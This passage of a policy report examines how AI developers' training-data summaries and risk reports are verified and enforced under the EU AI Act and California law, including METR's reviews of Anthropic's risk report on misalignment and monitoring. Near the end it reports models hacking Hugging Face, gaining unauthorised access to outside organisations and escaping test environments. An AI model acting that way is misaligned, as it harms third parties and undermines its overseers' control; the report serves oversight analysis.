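| Rerunning logged training | All the data, code and checkpoints, plus many chips | Shown on small models | Yes, if the hidden data are large |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Special software throughout training | Far too slow | In principle |

### Records, insiders and courts

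Ordinary investigation is more promising for now. An inspector could compare Larkfield's list of datasets with its storage logs, invoices and engineers' messages. The inspector could also check the reported number of training tokens against the compute used. If Larkfield reports 200 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, the Commission's formula gives about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for training. If the inspector estimates 2 × 10^25 from Larkfield's cloud bills, the unexplained compute is enough for another 4.7 trillion tokens. Larkfield might have an innocent explanation, such as extra passes through the same data. The method is also crude, since the 30% error that the Commission allows in compute estimates equals 3.6 trillion tokens here.

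With access to the model itself, including its token probabilities, officials could run the tests above under better conditions than an outsider could. They would still need another way to identify which missing dataset to test for.

An engineer who remembers a dataset missing from the disclosure could report an omission to the AI Office that no statistical test would find. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, but the engineer has to know that the omission was unlawful, which is hard when the template allows so many general answers. Workers who label data and companies that sell it may also notice a false description.

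Lawsuits have revealed the most about training data so far. In a copyright case against Meta, authors used court-ordered disclosure to get messages in which employees discussed downloads from LibGen, a large pirate library. The messages were unsealed in January 2025. In a case against OpenAI, a court let authors inspect the training data. Suing is slow and costly, and the travel writer probably lacks the evidence to start.

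An auditor could check the data routinely by drawing a random sample and tracing each item to its source, as China's standard provides. This works only if the auditor samples from everything the company trained on, because a company that chooses what the auditor sees can leave out any dataset it wants to hide.

Recital 108 of the AI Act says that the AI Office should monitor whether providers have met their copyright-policy and summary duties, without checking the training data work by work for copyright compliance. This is partly for practical reasons, since an official who checked one of Larkfield's 12 billion pages every second would need 380 years. EU lawmakers also left it to courts to decide whether someone infringed copyright. The travel writer therefore cannot ask the AI Office to look for her book. But the recital is about copyright compliance, so it should not stop officials from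 using an information request to get Larkfield's full list of datasets and comparing it with the public summary.

### Checking a risk assessment

A risk assessment is harder to verify than a list of sources because it is partly a forecast. Outsiders can only judge whether the evidence justifies the company's confidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that they can yet do even this well. She writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests.

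The most thorough attempts to check disclosures so far come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. One examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report's section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

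In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

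This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees that risk is low" would suggest. Limited capabilities are a good reason to feel reassured about July's models, but that reason will stop applying as models improve.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic's feedback.

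METR had far more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers could easily have inferred a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

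Outsiders learned of this difference only because METR had seen both versions, and they still can't judge most of the evidence for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Secrecy was less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions.

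Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some of its employees have close social ties to people at those companies, as METR discloses. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it grants METR. The possibility of withdrawal seems the most serious problem. METR does criticise Anthropic in public, and METR (2026) had already found that the equivalent section of February's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But unlike a bank supervisor, an evaluator that depends on the company's permission can be shut out when its findings matter most.

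### Does disclosure change what developers do?

Research on food labels offers some support for disclosure. A 2019 meta-analysis by Siyi Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling cut the trans fat in products by about 64%, though that figure comes from very few studies. The effect on what people ate was much smaller. Manufacturers apparently changed their recipes to avoid printing a high number, so a label can change products even if few shoppers read it.

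That depended on a specific number and an available substitute, and Shen and colleagues doubt that AI has either. A company can satisfy a vague law with a phrase such as "publicly available online content". If every model that writes good news articles was trained on copyrighted ones, a customer who objects has no alternative to switch to. Shen and colleagues would rather have disclosures written for journalists, researchers and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else.

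AI's own record is mixed. The Stanford report on child abuse images had a clear effect, as LAION withdrew its image dataset within days. But the researchers had an open index to search, which discloses far more than a summary does. Reviewers can also improve a company's documentation. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the company to update the public version to match the later one.

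Disclosure can also lead companies to disclose less. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3, a collection that turned out to contain pirated books, among the training data. Authors cited the paper when they sued Meta that July. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 without naming its datasets. It had probably made that decision before the lawsuit, but other developers could see that naming their datasets might help people sue them.

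Companies can also change their published safety commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin could hold the company to the commitment only because it had been published.

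Defenders of disclosure rules have a better argument in liability than in consumer pressure. It is hard to sue a company that says nothing, but if a company lies in an official document, regulators, customers and investors have a definite statement to use against it. The company also needs several employees to go along with the lie, and any of them might later talk.

How well this deters lying depends on the penalty. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue used pirated books and would certainly have to pay a $600 million settlement if it admitted this. If it hides the books from the EU and someone finds out, it pays the settlement plus a fine of up to $1.5 billion. With the maximum fine, lying costs more on average than admitting the use if the chance of discovery is above about 29%. In California, Shen and colleagues expect the state to enforce AB 2013 through its Unfair Competition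 Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one false summary as one violation, lying would cost less on average at almost any chance of discovery. Private lawsuits would add little deterrence, because claimants would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they could not collect the civil penalties.

Liability also does nothing about statements too vague to be false. No court could find OpenAI's phrase "trillions of tokens" false, for example. But if the EU form required a provider to state how many documents its weapons filter had removed, an engineer with the logs could disprove a false figure.

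## Compliance and enforcement since August 2025

From August 2025, providers that released a new general-purpose model in the EU had to publish a summary of its training data, but the Commission could not fine violators until August 2026. Five months after the requirement took effect, none of the leading companies had published a summary.

### Voluntary disclosure before the deadline

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a baseline for what companies disclose by choice. The average score was 40 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The Stanford-led team suspects that companies like these disclose enough to avoid a bad reputation but see little to gain from disclosing more.

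The new EU duty changed little at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) looked at three companies that had signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and gave one sentence about its training data. Google listed the types of sources behind Gemini 3, such as crawlers and user data, and Mistral wrote three sentences about Mistral Large 3. None of the three used the AI Office's template.

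Open Future thought that each company might be waiting for another to go first. It also suspected that the companies did not want to show that they had all trained on much the same public web, and predicted that their lists of top domains would be nearly identical. If so, the lists would give away few trade secrets. Eight months later, in August 2026, no provider had published such a list, so nobody could test the prediction.

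### How researchers grade the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues, two researchers in Dublin and one at Mozilla, designed the most systematic check of the summaries. They turned the template into 242 questions, asking separately, for example, whether a provider gives its name and its contact details. They then graded each document as follows:

1. One researcher scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second researcher checks the scores.
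2. They multiply each score by a weight, so that a question about data sources counts for more than one about a minor detail.
3. They average the scores for six qualities in each of eight sections. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards transparency, while accessibility and comprehension count towards usefulness.
4. They combine the sections into two percentages and convert these into letter grades.

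In January 2026 they found four summaries to grade, and a fifth document that resembled one.

| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 (Poland) | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft called the fifth document a "data summary card", and the researchers weren't sure it was meant to meet the EU duty. It had no section on user data. Where the template covers crawling, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question.

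The grades are useful for spotting a document like Microsoft's, but they do not measure legal compliance. To reward providers that go beyond the minimum, Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as required, so a provider that did exactly what the law requires could lose marks. The team also chose the weights itself and deducted points for things that matter little to an author, such as a web page that was awkward to save. Only the AI Office or a court can decide that a provider has broken the law, and a good grade does not show that a provider's statements are true.

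The method also favours developers with simple data, because the researchers skip questions that do not apply. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed material, which few of the template's questions cover. A company that crawls the web and trains on users' chats can lose marks on many more questions.

The overall percentages do not match simple averages of the section scores in the paper. For usefulness, simple averages would be about 70% for SmolLM3 and 83% for Bielik, but the published figures are 86% and 71%. A further weighting might explain this. Because the published figures reverse the order of the two models, it would be unwise to read much into the difference between a B and a C, though a gap as wide as A+ to F is more informative.

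The team asked the four providers with proper summaries to discuss the results, but only the Apertus developers had replied by the time the paper was written. They accepted the criticisms and promised to use them in their next summary. That summary's transparency grade dropped from A to B+, while its usefulness grade stayed at A+.

### From five documents to eighty

The leading companies were slow to comply. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. In March, Blankvoort and colleagues still could not find a summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

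By July, seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published training-data summaries for eleven models, according to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. He found no summaries using the template from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, and attributed most such absences to the grace period for older models. The grace period can't explain the missing summary for Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.

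The numbers then rose quickly. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the figures for 7 August, and the lab's online tracker gives those for early December.

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | 4, plus Microsoft's document | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

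The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the number of missing ones more than doubled because companies kept releasing models. The researchers found summaries for about two thirds of the entries on their lists in August and for a slightly smaller share in December.

Some of the increase also comes from models that did not need a summary yet. The AI Accountability Lab had not yet graded 16 of the 80 documents, and 12 of those came from Microsoft. One of the 12 is for Phi-1, a small model released in 2023 whose summary is not due until August 2027.

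Google has 14 of the 46 missing entries, Anthropic six and OpenAI four, so these three companies account for just over half. Some entries may not be breaches. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for its sister model GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built Sol on Luna without significantly changing the training data, one document might lawfully cover both. The lab calls its list preliminary and says it will treat such models as separate in future.

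But the list probably omits some models that need a summary. Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot, two Chinese developers whose models anyone can download, appears among the published summaries or the missing ones.

### Small projects and large companies

Small and publicly funded projects have much better grades than the leading companies.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
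| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France, Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha, Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
| Adobe, Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

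Of the 64 graded documents, 11 got at least a B+ for usefulness, and only one of them, Adobe's, came from a large company. Another 27 got a D+ or worse. All the graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+.

Simpler data partly explains this. Pleias trains on openly licensed and public-domain text, so it can name its sources without inviting a lawsuit. But simpler data does not explain why large companies leave out facts they must know, such as which websites they crawled most.

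Signing the Code of Practice seems to have made little difference. Anthropic signed all of it and Meta signed none, yet they received the same grades. xAI refused to sign the chapter on transparency and received slightly better grades than both.

Even a company with a good record of voluntary disclosure may not have published a summary. IBM ranked first by a wide margin in the 2025 transparency index, but the lab has found no EU summary from it and lists four of its Granite models as missing one. IBM may well have disclosed more about its data elsewhere than OpenAI did in the official form. But an author comparing the two companies would still have to read documents with different headings, which is the problem the template was supposed to solve.

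### What the companies leave out

The first difficulty is finding the summaries. The Act requires providers to publish them but does not say exactly where, and the lab's researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its other documents on the models. Formats also vary, and Maynard had to extract one summary from the source code of an interactive web page.

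It can also be hard to tell which model a summary describes. Google published single documents for whole families of models, even where it had trained the models differently. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries, which often show real differences within a family.

Most providers name Common Crawl without saying which edition they used. Common Crawl releases new editions regularly, so the omission matters to someone like the travel writer, who added an opt-out to her site in March 2025. A 2024 edition would contain pages copied before she objected, while a 2026 edition might contain pages copied afterwards.

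The missing domain lists are the clearest failure, because the template explicitly asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries don't show which websites its crawler visited. Mistral did not even name its crawler, so a website owner would not know which one to block.

Some companies give noncommittal answers. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it filtered the data for the model in question. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a given date. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, although the template covers it.

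Many of these faults would be easy to fix. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, propose that the AI Office host every summary on one website and have providers submit them through an online form there. The software could then reject any form without a domain list, much as the EU's chemicals agency rejects incomplete dossiers. A central list would also save researchers from guessing whether a summary is missing or just hard to find.

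### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a national regulator cannot step in if the office is slow. It can increase the pressure on a provider in roughly this order:

1. It discusses the problem informally. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as "a first tool of choice".
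2. It sends a formal request for information. If the provider does not answer, the office can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond.
3. It evaluates the model itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can do so if the information is insufficient or the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
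4. It requires the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It fines the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office has also opened channels for tips. The European Commission describes one for people who work with providers, one for downstream developers, and a public tool for complaints about AI systems that the office supervises. None is obviously meant for an author who thinks a model's training-data summary is incomplete.

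The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Just over 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

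In its cost estimate, The Future Society assumed that a developer needs five people for three months to evaluate one model. At that rate, 36 officials could evaluate seven models at a time, or 28 a year, if they did nothing else. They could properly examine the most worrying models but not routinely repeat every company's tests.

Checking summaries takes far less work. An official who spent two hours comparing each of the 80 documents with the template would finish in about four weeks.

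### The first requests for information

Enforcement appears to have started on 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives for the first formal requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers, so he is in a good position to know. Virkkunen also told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August). Some news reports give 1 September, but that is when the Commission discussed the requests publicly, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story in The Star.

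The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about two main concerns. The first was how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The second was how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission did not send these questions to every such developer, because it had already been talking closely with some of them.

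The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named them.

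By this account, the copyright requests were aimed mainly at companies that had published or answered nothing, so a company with a summary that gave little detail might not have received a request. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra nine days after the first requests went out, and the summary still left out the list of domains.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the summer's incidents

The Commission soon focused more on security than on summaries. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into Hugging Face during security tests. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests.

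The Commission sharpened its language in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

In October the Commission demanded information from both companies about the incidents. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. In November the AI Office also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

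The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, as the New York Times pointed out in an article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, and a company could argue that an escape from a test environment falls under that exemption. The Commission could reasonably answer that it expects providers to assess systemic risk from the start of the main training run, and that a model breaking out of a test and hacking another company is good evidence of a poor assessment. The exemption would also be of little help if the company had already released the model. But if the companies win this argument, the Act will have a large gap, because some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development come before its release.

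On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was studying the companies' answers. She cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by then.

The Commission is also preparing for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten. Companies would see the Commission's evidence only through outside advisers.

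### Has dialogue worked?

The Commission expected to continue its dialogues with providers after August and, if anything, to hold more of them. Dialogue has clear advantages for a small office. Companies may share more in a conversation than in a letter their lawyers have edited, and nobody yet knows exactly what an adequate assessment of systemic risk looks like. An official who discusses a company's methods can learn from them and perhaps improve them. A premature fine might only lead to years in court.

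The training-data summaries reflect poorly on the cooperative approach. After a year of cooperation, Maynard found only 11 models with summaries. A few weeks later, just after the enforcement powers took effect, the AI Accountability Lab found 39. The lab may have searched better, but the approaching deadline probably explains much of the increase.

The formal requests may have helped as well. In early August the lab knew of a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The Commission then wrote to companies in Asia and elsewhere, and by December the tracker also included summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. This evidence is only suggestive, since the tracker shows when researchers found a document rather than why a company wrote it.

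Pressure has so far increased the number of summaries but not their quality. The AI Office could announce in a short notice that a form without a domain list is incomplete, give providers a month to correct it, and fine any that refused. It would not have to judge whether a model is safe. The office apparently chose to start with security instead, as Borak (2026) had predicted in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*. That was a sensible priority for its specialists after the summer's incidents, but a few other officials could still have read the forms.

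Others want the Commission to go further on safety too. Axel Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, The Future Society, two other non-profits and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their compute and test results, which would take more staff than the AI Office has.

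### Enforcement in California

xAI's challenge is still the most prominent legal fight over California's AB 2013. No major case has yet shown how the attorney general would respond to an incomplete training data summary.

California's attorney general has reason to be cautious while xAI's appeal is pending. If the state sued a company for disclosing too little, it would have to explain how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, and xAI could use the answer to argue that the law requires disclosing trade secrets or is too vague. But while the state waits, other developers can see that a few general paragraphs have been enough so far.
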